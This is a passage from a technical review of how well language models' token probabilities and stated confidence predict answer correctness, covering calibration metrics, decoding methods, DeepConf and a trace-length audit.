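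Discrimination improved with accuracy. Average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which got 29% of the questions right, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which got 87% right. Across the 14 models, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.83. But Mixtral 8x7B and SOLAR 10.7B got more than two thirds of the questions right and had AUROCs of only 0.62 and 0.60, while Llama 3 8B got 59% right and had an AUROC of 0.71. Average AUROC was only 0.58 on WinoGrande, a set of deliberately tricky sentences with ambiguous pronouns, although the models were about as accurate there as on the other datasets.

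A miscalibrated confidence score can still be useful with a suitable threshold. Plaut and colleagues used 20 labelled questions to choose the confidence below which a model should abstain. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for an error. Abstention raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. These are old models, and every answer was one token, which is an easier test than a long response.

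### Four levels of comparison

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured the link between sequence probability and correctness in four ways: across problems, across responses to one problem, across the settings of a decoding method, and across decoding methods. They used 14 open models with up to 8 billion parameters: eight from the Qwen3 family, four from Qwen2.5 and two from Olmo 3, half of them base models and half post-trained. (The paper gives the number as 12 in one place, but the models it lists add up to 14.)

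The six benchmarks were MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (exam questions), MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and IFEval (instructions about the form of a text). Each contributed up to 500 problems.

Four of the eight decoding methods change the choice of each token: low-temperature sampling, top-k, top-p and ε-sampling, which drops every token below a fixed probability. The other four look for probable whole responses. Beam search extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable. Best-of-N draws N complete responses and returns the most probable one. Scalable power sampling and power-SMC both approximate the power distribution,

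$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)\propto P(y\mid x)^\alpha$$

which is the model's ordinary distribution at $\alpha=1$ and moves towards the most probable responses as $\alpha$ grows.

For each model, decoding method and benchmark, Zenn and Geiping sorted the responses by log-probability into ten equal groups and compared each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlation was nearly perfect on MATH500 and weaker but still positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU. The decoding method made little difference, except for beam search.

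On IFEval, the correlation was negative for base models, often strongly. The researchers suggest that these models had seen little instruction-following text, or that they can't tell when likely text breaks the instructions. For example, an ordinary paragraph with commas is a very probable continuation of most prompts, but it is a wrong answer if the prompt forbids commas. Post-trained models had a small positive correlation on the same benchmark.

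Correlations between group averages make the link between log-probability and accuracy look stronger than it is for single responses. If accuracy rises evenly from 45% in the least probable group to 55% in the most probable, and log-probability also rises evenly, the correlation between the group averages is exactly 1. But AUROC is then only about 0.54 if log-probability doesn't predict correctness within each group. Zenn and Geiping also computed rank correlations on individual responses and found the same pattern, but with less extreme values.

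Hard problems often need long solutions, which have lower sequence probabilities. But normalising for length hardly changed the rank correlations across problems, so length can't be the main reason for the link between confidence and success.

The link between confidence and correctness was stronger where models were more accurate. Over all benchmarks and methods, the strength of the link had a correlation with accuracy of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Plaut and colleagues found a similar pattern across chat models. Confidence is therefore least informative on the problems where a model fails most often. The link was also more consistently positive for post-trained models than for base models, which surprised the researchers because base models are known for good calibration. The two findings are compatible because semantic calibration is based on the total probability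 of an answer over all its wordings, while these correlations are based on single written responses.

The link between log-probability and correctness nearly disappeared among responses to the same problem. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.25 and correlated their log-probabilities with their correctness. The correlations were spread evenly around zero for both base and post-trained models, and MATH500 was the only benchmark with a positive average. Correlations tended to be higher on prompts that the model usually got right, but they varied widely.

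Weighting votes by probability is therefore unlikely to help much. With ordinary low-temperature samples, it mostly did worse than giving every response one vote. That result is about the probability of whole responses and doesn't cover voting schemes that filter out traces with low local confidence.

**Across settings and methods.** A simple identity explains why this matters for decoding. Let $c$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. As $\alpha$ increases, the solve rate on a prompt changes at the rate

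$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb E_{p_\alpha}[c]=\mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(c,\log P(y\mid x)\big)$$

Favouring probable responses raises the solve rate only if right responses to the same prompt tend to be more probable than wrong ones. Suppose a model can write a correct solution in three ways, each with probability 0.2, and one wrong solution with probability 0.4. Its solve rate is 0.6. If each probability is raised to the power $\alpha$ and the results are rescaled to sum to 1, the solve rate falls to 0.43 at $\alpha=2$ and 0.16 at $\alpha=4$, because the wrong solution is the most probable response. A strong link between confidence and solve rate across problems does not show whether the solve rate on a given problem will fall in this way.

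The experiments fit this account. Changing a method's settings to produce more probable responses lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. Zenn and Geiping then compared each method, at its best setting, with a baseline of sampling at a temperature of 0.25, and none reliably beat it on all benchmarks. The two power-sampling methods consistently found more probable responses, but not always more accurate ones. Beam search often gave responses that were both less probable and less accurate. The researchers suspect that this was due to the software they used, which normalises beam scores for length and produced very long responses.

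In the abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, Zenn and Geiping are more favourable to power sampling, writing that it often produces responses that are both more likely and more correct than the baseline's. The detailed results support this best on MATH500, the only benchmark where more probable responses to the same prompt also tended to be correct more often. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed.

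These tests limited responses to 3,072 tokens and switched off Qwen3's long reasoning mode. With that mode on, the models often ran out of tokens before answering. The results therefore apply better to short written solutions than to the long traces of current reasoning models.

### Easy and hard problems in one pool

The contrast between the first two comparisons suggests that sequence probability mostly tracks how hard a problem is for the model. That is enough for tasks such as deciding which problems to pass to a person, but it doesn't help with choosing between two attempts at the same problem. A correlation across problems also can't establish whether a model detects its own mistakes.

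Pooling an easy dataset with a hard one can inflate AUROC in the same way, even if confidence doesn't predict correctness within either dataset. Plaut and colleagues avoided this problem by computing AUROC separately for each dataset and then averaging. But a single dataset can still mix easy and hard topics, and MMLU covers dozens of subjects.

A stricter test would compare confidence with a predictor that never sees the model's response, such as one based on the topic, the length of the question or the success rate of other models. If confidence did no better, it would only measure general difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues came close to this with their test of two differently trained models, although they used a trained predictor and not the probabilities of generated tokens.

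A single attempt per problem can also make a good score look worse than it is. If a benchmark's solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a score that equals every problem's true solve rate has an AUROC of only 0.83, because chance still affects whether each attempt succeeds. An AUROC of 0.80 on such a benchmark would therefore be close to the highest that can be expected from knowing the solve rates.

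The proportion of right answers in the test set also affects calibration results. *Probability is Not Enough* computes both ECE and AUROC on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Balancing a set by random selection leaves AUROC unchanged on average, but it can change ECE substantially. A model that is right 95% of the time and always 95% confident is perfectly calibrated in use, but its ECE on a balanced set would be 0.45.

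### Full responses against final answers

Zenn and Geiping always computed the score over the whole response. Ma and colleagues tested whether computing it from the final answer alone would work better, using five open models on three sets of mathematical word problems (GSM8K, GSMHard and SVAMP). They also tested two methods that need extra computation, self-verification and dropout.

Self-verification is the true-or-false method of Kadavath and colleagues. Dropout switches off random parts of the network. Ma and colleagues kept the written response fixed, recomputed the probabilities of the answer tokens $T$ times with different parts switched off, and measured how much the results disagreed at each answer token:

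$$D=H(\bar P)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(P_t)$$

$P_t$ is the distribution in run $t$, $\bar P$ is the average distribution across runs, and $H$ is entropy. If all runs give the same distribution, $D$ is zero. The confidence at that token is $1-D$, cut off at 0 and 1, and the final score is the average of this confidence over the answer tokens. The average distribution settled after about five runs.

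The table gives the ECE of each score. The answer-only column uses the arithmetic mean of the answer tokens' probabilities, and the geometric mean gave almost the same values.

| Model | Test set | Accuracy | Full response, arithmetic mean | Full response, geometric mean | Answer tokens only | Self-verification | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
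| | GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| | SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.218 | 0.055 | 0.108 |
| | GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.725 | 0.251 | 0.078 |
| | SVAMP | 0.820 | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.304 | 0.315 | 0.168 |
| | GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.637 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
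| | SVAMP | 0.728 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.244 | 0.241 | 0.174 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| | GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
| | SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.938 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| | GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.298 | 0.285 | 0.188 |
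| | SVAMP | 0.943 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.061 |

For the two Qwen models, the ECE of the answer-only score nearly equals the error rate. Qwen3-4B-Instruct got 29.9% of GSMHard wrong and had an ECE of 0.298, which means its confidence was close to 1 on nearly every answer, right or wrong. The final answer line mostly copies a result the derivation has already reached, so earlier errors don't lower the line's probability.

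In all 15 rows, the arithmetic mean had a lower ECE when taken over the full response than over the answer tokens. Ma and colleagues found a likely source of the extra information in Llama-3.1-8B's responses to GSM8K. Average token probabilities started out the same in responses with correct and incorrect final answers, then tended to rise in the correct ones and fall in the incorrect ones. No single token was enough to identify an error, but small differences accumulated over the response.

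ECE alone can't show that full-response scores are more informative, and the study doesn't report AUROC. Nearly all these scores were too high on the harder problems, so any change that lowered them would have reduced ECE there, even if the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better. A geometric mean can never exceed the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so using it would also help an overconfident model. That it beat the arithmetic mean for all five models on GSMHard therefore doesn't establish Ma and colleagues' interpretation, that occasional improbable steps are evidence of error.

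Brier scores give a better idea of how informative a confidence score is. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's full-response arithmetic mean had a Brier score of 0.131. Always stating the model's accuracy of 82.4% as the confidence would give 0.145, so the mean carried some information about which answers were right, though not much.

Self-verification greatly reduced ECE for the two Llama models but very little for the others. Ma and colleagues also added the verification question to the end of the response instead of creating a new prompt containing the original question and the response. This reduced the number of tokens to process by 88% on average, and ECE stayed the same or improved in 10 of the 15 cases.

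Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for every model, but the comparison favours it because Ma and colleagues used 100 labelled problems to choose a separate dropout rate for each model and dataset, and did not tune the raw token scores. The rate had a large effect on ECE, which for Llama-3.1-8B on the labelled GSM8K problems was 0.159 at a rate of 10% and 0.510 at 15%. A higher rate makes the runs disagree more, which lowers confidence, and four of the five models needed a higher rate on GSMHard than on the easier sets. Much of dropout's advantage may therefore come from fitting the overall level of confidence to the dataset.

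Ma and colleagues think DeepSeek-R1-8B's low accuracy is mainly due to a mismatch in answer format. Its developers trained it to put the final answer in a box, but the test software looked for the answer after a row of hash signs. If they are right, the software marked some correct solutions wrong, and no measure of confidence in the mathematics could have predicted those marking errors.

### Recalibration and its transfer

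If confidence is merely too high, labelled examples can correct it. Ma and colleagues tried isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve from confidence to accuracy, and simpler methods with one or two fitted parameters. For answer tokens, the simpler method was temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a fitted constant. On GSMHard, isotonic regression cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's answer-only score from 0.622 to 0.064.

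With this model, 50 labelled examples were enough for a large improvement on all three datasets, and GSMHard needed the fewest. Overconfidence is visible only in errors, and a random sample of 50 problems would contain about 32 errors on GSMHard but about 9 on GSM8K. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, a GSM8K sample of that size would contain about two. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing a sample with more errors, which would reduce the number of labels needed on easy datasets.

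A score can have a low ECE after recalibration and still not be useful. The next table compares the Brier score of answer-only confidence after temperature scaling with that of a constant prediction equal to the model's accuracy on the same problems.

| Model | Test set | Recalibrated answer confidence | Constant equal to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 0.219 | 0.228 |
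| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSMHard | 0.210 | 0.210 |

For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the recalibrated score was no better than giving every answer the same confidence. It reflected little more than the model's overall accuracy on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B's score was only slightly better than a constant confidence.

A fitted map depends on the model's accuracy on the dataset used to fit it, so it often fails elsewhere. Ma and colleagues fitted maps for answer-only confidence on one model and dataset, then applied them unchanged to another. In the table, negative changes are improvements.

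| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE before | Change, isotonic regression | Change, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | −0.003 | −0.002 |
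| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | −0.185 | −0.003 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | −0.527 | −0.318 |

Applying a map fitted on easy problems to hard ones helped because the raw scores on the hard set were far too high, so even a mild reduction made them more accurate. The reduction was still much too small, and Llama's ECE on GSMHard remained at 0.413. A map fitted on problems the model often got wrong generally made it underconfident on problems it usually solved.

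The worst result came from applying Qwen's GSM8K map to Llama. Qwen's confidence was almost always extremely close to 1, and its rare lower values probably came mostly from wrong answers. Llama had such values on many right answers, which the map would have marked as likely errors. The same raw confidence can therefore correspond to different chances of being correct in two models, even on identical problems. A developer who changes the model or the mix of problems needs new labelled examples.

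### Token probabilities and stated confidence on the same questions

Asking a model how sure it is requires no access to token probabilities, so it matters whether its stated confidence is as good an estimate as one based on those probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier studies reached opposite conclusions, and that which method is better can depend on how researchers measure it, even when the model's answers are the same.

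Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared token confidence with stated confidence on the same rows of data. Their main comparison used five post-trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with ten options. Token confidence was the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all valid letters. For stated confidence, they used a follow-up prompt to ask the model for its confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1.

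| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities for every model. On average it exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points, and asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not change the direction of the result. Token probabilities were also far from reliable, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of almost 0.5 for Gemma-3-4B. On four easier benchmarks, neither method was consistently better. The advantage of token probabilities was therefore largest when small models answered hard questions without reasoning, and it may not hold for larger models or longer responses.

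Karmakar and Chatterjee measured calibration, so their results don't show which score ranks answers better. Some evidence on ranking comes from *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which reports an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.68 for stated confidence in small models. Between 87% and 97% of the stated values were at the top of the scale, so a threshold can't separate most of the answers.

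Stated confidence can also be missing altogether. On SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence number in only 0.2% of its replies with one wording of the question, but in 94% with another. An average over the readable replies would leave out the rest without showing how many there were.

Token probabilities are always available, but researchers have to choose how to turn them into a confidence score. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.06, the other letters 0.01 in total, and the remaining 0.93 to words such as "The" that could begin an explanation. The raw confidence in B is 0.06, while the confidence relative to the valid letters is 0.86. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that switching between these definitions changed expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average over 125 combinations of model, dataset and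 prompt. In one case, ECE fell from 0.891 to 0.066 with no change in the model. Part of the difference arose because their software used one rule to identify the chosen letter and another to grade it. With a single rule for both, the average change was 0.114.

The marking rule had an even larger effect when models reasoned before answering. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options, the original rule marked a response correct only if it or its last line began with the right letter. This gave the five models accuracies of 10% to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A rule that searched the same responses for the chosen letter gave 47% to 71%. A study of confidence that used the original rule would count many right answers as errors.

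## Experiments on confidence during reasoning

Most of the benchmark results above come from short responses, but current reasoning models often write traces of thousands of tokens before they answer. A confidence score can help choose between finished traces or stop a bad one early. It can also mislead in new ways, because long and short traces differ in more than how likely they are to be correct.

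### Self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, looked for a way to pick the best of $N$ responses without training a second model to judge them. Their score measures how far the model's distribution at each step is from a uniform one, and averages this over the response:

$$\text{self-certainty}=-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_{i,j}\big)$$

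Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, $V$ is the vocabulary size and $p_{i,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ at step $i$. The score is zero if all tokens are equally likely at every step and rises as the distributions become more peaked. Entropy weights each token by its probability, but self-certainty weights all $V$ tokens equally and therefore mostly reflects how improbable the unlikely tokens are.

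Kang and colleagues drew 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B on LiveBench-Math, a set of problems released after the model. When they picked the most confident response to each question, self-certainty was the only score whose accuracy kept improving as the number of responses rose to 64. The others, including perplexity and entropy, levelled off or declined after 16. Those scores tended to favour longer responses. Perplexity also gave high confidence to responses that never reached an answer. Many of these repeated themselves, which made their text easy to predict.

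Even so, picking the most confident response did worse than a simple majority vote. On the MATH benchmark with 64 responses, self-certainty alone got 56.7% right and majority voting 63.4%. Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two. They ranked the responses by self-certainty and gave the response at rank $r$

$$v(r)=(N-r+1)^p$$

votes for its answer. At $p=0$ this is majority voting, and as $p$ grows the most confident response decides alone. With the best of the exponents they tried, 1.2, accuracy was 64.1%, only 0.7 points above the plain vote. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved from 87.6% to 88.1% in a single trial. Self-certainty has a clearer use in tasks such as code generation, where nearly every response is different and a vote is impossible. There it beat always taking the most probable next token.

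### How DeepConf works

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, adapted this idea to long reasoning traces in a method called DeepConf. It uses only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step, which inference software can return cheaply. The confidence at step $i$ is

$$C_i=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_i^{(j)}$$

where $p_i^{(j)}$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token. The minus sign can look like a mistake, since improbable tokens raise the score. But if one token takes nearly all the probability, the other $k-1$ have very little left, and their large negative logarithms dominate the average.

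DeepConf's token confidence, $C_i$, changes little when the model is split between two tokens, and falls mainly when many tokens are plausible. Suppose $k$ is 20. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the other 19 share the rest equally, $C_i$ is 7.2. If two tokens have 0.495 each and the other 18 share the remaining 0.01 equally, $C_i$ is still 6.8, although entropy rises from 0.09 to 0.77. If all 20 tokens have a probability of 0.05, $C_i$ drops to 3.0.

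Averaging $C_i$ over a whole trace gives a score very similar to self-certainty. Fu and colleagues argue that this average can hide a short breakdown in the reasoning, just as one bad step barely changes a geometric mean over a thousand tokens. They instead average over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens, and score the trace in one of three ways. The lowest-window score is the smallest window average in the trace. The bottom-10% score is the mean of the lowest tenth of the window averages. Tail confidence is the average over the last 2,048 tokens, where the model usually settles on its answer.

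In the offline version, the model first completes all its traces. DeepConf keeps the top 10% or the top 90% by confidence, and each remaining trace votes for its answer with a weight equal to its confidence. The online version saves tokens by stopping traces early:

1. The model writes 16 complete warm-up traces for the problem, and DeepConf computes the lowest-window score of each.
2. DeepConf sets a threshold that would keep the top 10% of these traces (the "low" setting) or the top 90% (the "high" setting).
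3. It adds up the weighted votes. If one answer has at least 95% of the total weight, it returns that answer.
4. Otherwise the model starts another trace. DeepConf stops this trace as soon as the average over its latest window falls below the threshold.
5. A trace that reaches an answer adds its vote, and the procedure returns to step 3 until it has used its budget, for example 512 traces.

DeepConf sets a separate threshold for each problem, so it never compares confidence on an easy problem with confidence on a hard one. However, the threshold in the low setting is based on the top 10% of 16 traces, which is only one or two traces, so it is sensitive to chance.

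Step 3 decides whether a problem needs more samples, and it does so with the weighted vote share of the leading answer $\hat a$:

$$\beta=\frac{V(\hat a)}{\sum_a V(a)}$$

where $V(a)$ is the total weight of the traces that end in answer $a$. This is a form of answer agreement. The weights change it little: weighting the votes without discarding any traces left average accuracy at 83.0% with whole-trace confidence and raised it to 83.2% with tail confidence, against 83.0% for an unweighted vote. If all 16 warm-up traces reach the same wrong answer, DeepConf returns it without sampling further.

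Much of the saving in tokens comes from this agreement rule. On AIME24, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B used 200 million tokens to generate 512 full traces per problem. In the high setting, stopping weak traces alone reduced this to 194 million, and adding the agreement rule reduced it to 88 million. In the low setting, stopping weak traces reduced it to 140 million, and adding the rule reduced it to 66 million. Fu and colleagues report savings of up to 84.7% relative to a majority vote that always uses 512 traces. A majority vote with the same 95% agreement rule would also have saved many of those tokens.

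### Gains and losses

Fu and colleagues tested DeepConf on five open reasoning models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, using four mathematics competitions and GPQA. For each problem they generated 4,096 traces, then repeatedly drew sets of 512 from them. The table shows some of their accuracy results, in per cent. The last row averages over 23 pairs of model and test set.

| Model | Test set | Majority vote | Top 10% by whole-trace confidence | Top 10% by lowest window | Top 10% by tail confidence |
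|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME25 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT25 | 69.6 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME25 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME24 | 85.3 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT25 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME25 | 97.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT25 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
| Average of 23 pairs | | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 84.5 |

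The same filter can help one model and harm another on identical problems. Filtering by tail confidence raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on HMMT25 by 14.3 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 4.0. Across 20 pairs of model and mathematics competition, keeping the top 10% by lowest-window score raised accuracy in 12 cases, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in eight, by up to 4.7, for an average gain of 1.2 points. Keeping the top 90% was safer but raised accuracy by only 0.17 points on average.

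Local scores improve on whole-trace scores less than the argument about hidden breakdowns suggests. Tail confidence beat whole-trace confidence by only 0.6 points on average, and for DeepSeek-8B the whole-trace score did slightly better on both competitions in the table. However, using the whole-trace score risks a large loss, such as the 12.6 points that GPT-OSS-120B lost on HMMT25. Keeping the 10% of traces with the highest confidence in their first 10% of tokens lowered average accuracy to 81.9%, perhaps because reasoning traces tend to begin by restating the problem and planning.

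HMMT25 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. DeepSeek-8B's gain equals a little over four problems, and GPT-OSS-120B's loss equals about one. Fu and colleagues repeated every test 64 times, drawing new traces for the same problems each time. This removes most of the sampling noise but doesn't show how the method would do on other problems.

Even a score that is not very informative can produce such large swings. Suppose 40% of a model's traces on a problem are right, 60% give the same wrong answer, and confidence is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean half a standard deviation higher among the right traces. The AUROC within this problem is only 0.64, yet 61% of the most confident tenth of traces are right, so filtering changes the vote from wrong to right. If instead 60% of the traces are right and the wrong ones are more confident by the same margin,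 only 39% of the most confident tenth are right, and the vote changes from right to wrong. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to such "confidently wrong" cases.

Filtering can only help if confidence distinguishes right from wrong traces on the same problem. Sequence probability mostly failed to do this in Zenn and Geiping's tests of short responses. DeepConf's gains don't contradict that result, because it uses a different score and much longer traces, but they do raise the question of what the score detects in a long trace.

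### The length audit

Mallappa (2026) tested whether DeepConf's lowest-window score only picks out short traces in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*. Earlier work had shown that a reasoning model's shorter traces are more often right. Mallappa sampled 8,000 traces, 16 for each of 200 MATH500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. They came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

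All the AUROC values compare right and wrong traces on the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't inflate them. They exclude traces that hit the 8,192-token limit before answering. Only 31 problems from MATH500 and 96 from GSM8K had both right and wrong answers and could be used.

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from the score and from the logarithm of trace length, then fitted a straight line across all problems to predict the score from the length. The residual served as a new score. The table also includes a detector, with weights learned from other problems, that measures how strongly confidence fluctuates at different speeds, from slow drifts to changes between neighbouring tokens.

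| Ranking traces by | MATH500 | MATH500, length removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness | 0.715 | – | 0.636 | – |
| Lowest 2,048-token window | 0.585 | 0.486 | 0.625 | 0.520 |
| Learned fluctuation detector | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.644 | 0.601 |

A trace's shortness predicted correctness better than its lowest-window score on MATH500, by 0.130 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.257), and about equally well on GSM8K. With the effect of length removed, the lowest-window score was no better than chance on MATH500 (0.372 to 0.607) or GSM8K (0.463 to 0.575), though these intervals leave room for a small effect, especially on MATH500. The fluctuation detector remained somewhat informative on GSM8K, because confidence in wrong traces changed relatively more from token to token.

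When a trace's score is its lowest window average, longer traces tend to score lower even if the model is equally confident in them, because they have more windows. The coldest day of a year is usually colder than the coldest day of a single week for the same reason. A 20,480-token trace has ten separate windows and a 4,096-token trace has two. If window averages were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the lowest would on average be 1.54 standard deviations below the mean in the longer trace and 0.56 below in the shorter one.

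This effect matters only if the window averages vary enough. Mallappa found that confidence drifts slowly, staying high or low over long stretches. Averaging over a window removes rapid fluctuations but keeps most of this drift. If each token's confidence were independent of its neighbours', averaging 2,048 of them would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of about 45, and the minimum would hardly change with length.

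A shuffling test supports the explanation. Mallappa took traces of at least 6,144 tokens and compared the lowest-window score of the first 2,048 tokens with that of the first 6,144 in the same trace, so differences between traces can't affect the result. The score fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Shuffling the token confidences, which destroys the slow drift, reduced the fall to about 0.15. Another test kept the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency but randomised their timing, and the score fell by 1.10 and 0.75 respectively. Drift unrelated to the reasoning can therefore produce a fall at least as large as the real one. The second test can't completely rule out a systematic decline in confidence, because a steady decline also counts as slow variation.

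Among correct traces on MATH500, the average confidence of a whole trace had a rank correlation of only −0.08 with length, compared with −0.50 for the lowest-window score. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' observation that self-certainty is nearly independent of length. On GSM8K, however, average confidence also had a correlation of −0.50 with length.

Removing the effect of trace length may also remove real information, because a model that runs into difficulty may hesitate, which both lengthens the trace and lowers confidence. Mallappa found that confidence dropped by 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations at words such as "Wait" and recovered within about 50 tokens. The drop looked the same in right and wrong traces, but wrong traces had more of these words per thousand tokens (6.7 against 5.8 on MATH500). The length-removed AUROC therefore shows whether confidence adds information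 beyond length, but it doesn't show whether confidence responds to difficulty in the reasoning.

Mallappa's audit differs from Fu and colleagues' tests of DeepConf in several ways that make a negative result more likely. Mallappa's model has 1.5 billion parameters, while the models in the DeepConf tests have 8 to 120 billion. Many of Mallappa's traces were shorter than one 2,048-token window (44% on MATH500 and 75% on GSM8K), so their lowest-window score was the same as their average confidence. With 16 traces per problem, the top 10% is one or two votes, compared with about 51 in the DeepConf tests.

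A better confidence score could also have gained little on MATH500. Majority voting got 92.0% of the problems right, and at least one of the 16 traces was right on 92.5%, so a perfect way of choosing traces would have gained only one problem in 200. On GSM8K, a perfect choice could have raised accuracy from 91.0% to 98.0%, but filtering by the various scores gave between 87.7% and 93.3%, with no consistent gain. Mallappa therefore doesn't claim that DeepConf fails on larger models and harder problems.

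Fu and colleagues do not include trace length among the scores they compare, so their results do not settle the matter either. The drift explanation applies to the lowest-window score but not to tail confidence, which averages over the same number of tokens in every sufficiently long trace. In Mallappa's test, though, shortness matched or beat tail confidence too. Ranking Fu and colleagues' 4,096 traces per problem by length would show how much of DeepSeek-8B's gain requires token probabilities.

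Output length can predict correctness well on one kind of problem but less well on another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for length on MATH-500 across eight models. The average was 0.872 for models trained to reason and 0.878 for the others. Much of this probably reflects difficulty, since harder problems need longer solutions. Mallappa found an AUROC of only 0.715 when comparing solutions to the same problem. In the 2026 paper, the AUROC for length fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 on a different kind of problem, and length was the least transferable score measured.

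*U-Space* (2026) separates the effect of length on confidence from the effect of correctness. The researchers kept the question and answer fixed and gave the model increasingly long reasoning blocks that added no relevant information. Confidence scores still changed, some in opposite directions, depending on how each score combined the tokens.

### Calibration as reasoning proceeds

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, reports that a model's calibration worsened as it got closer to its answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worked through 300 GSM8K problems step by step, and Zhao compared a confidence score for each step with the correctness of the final answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

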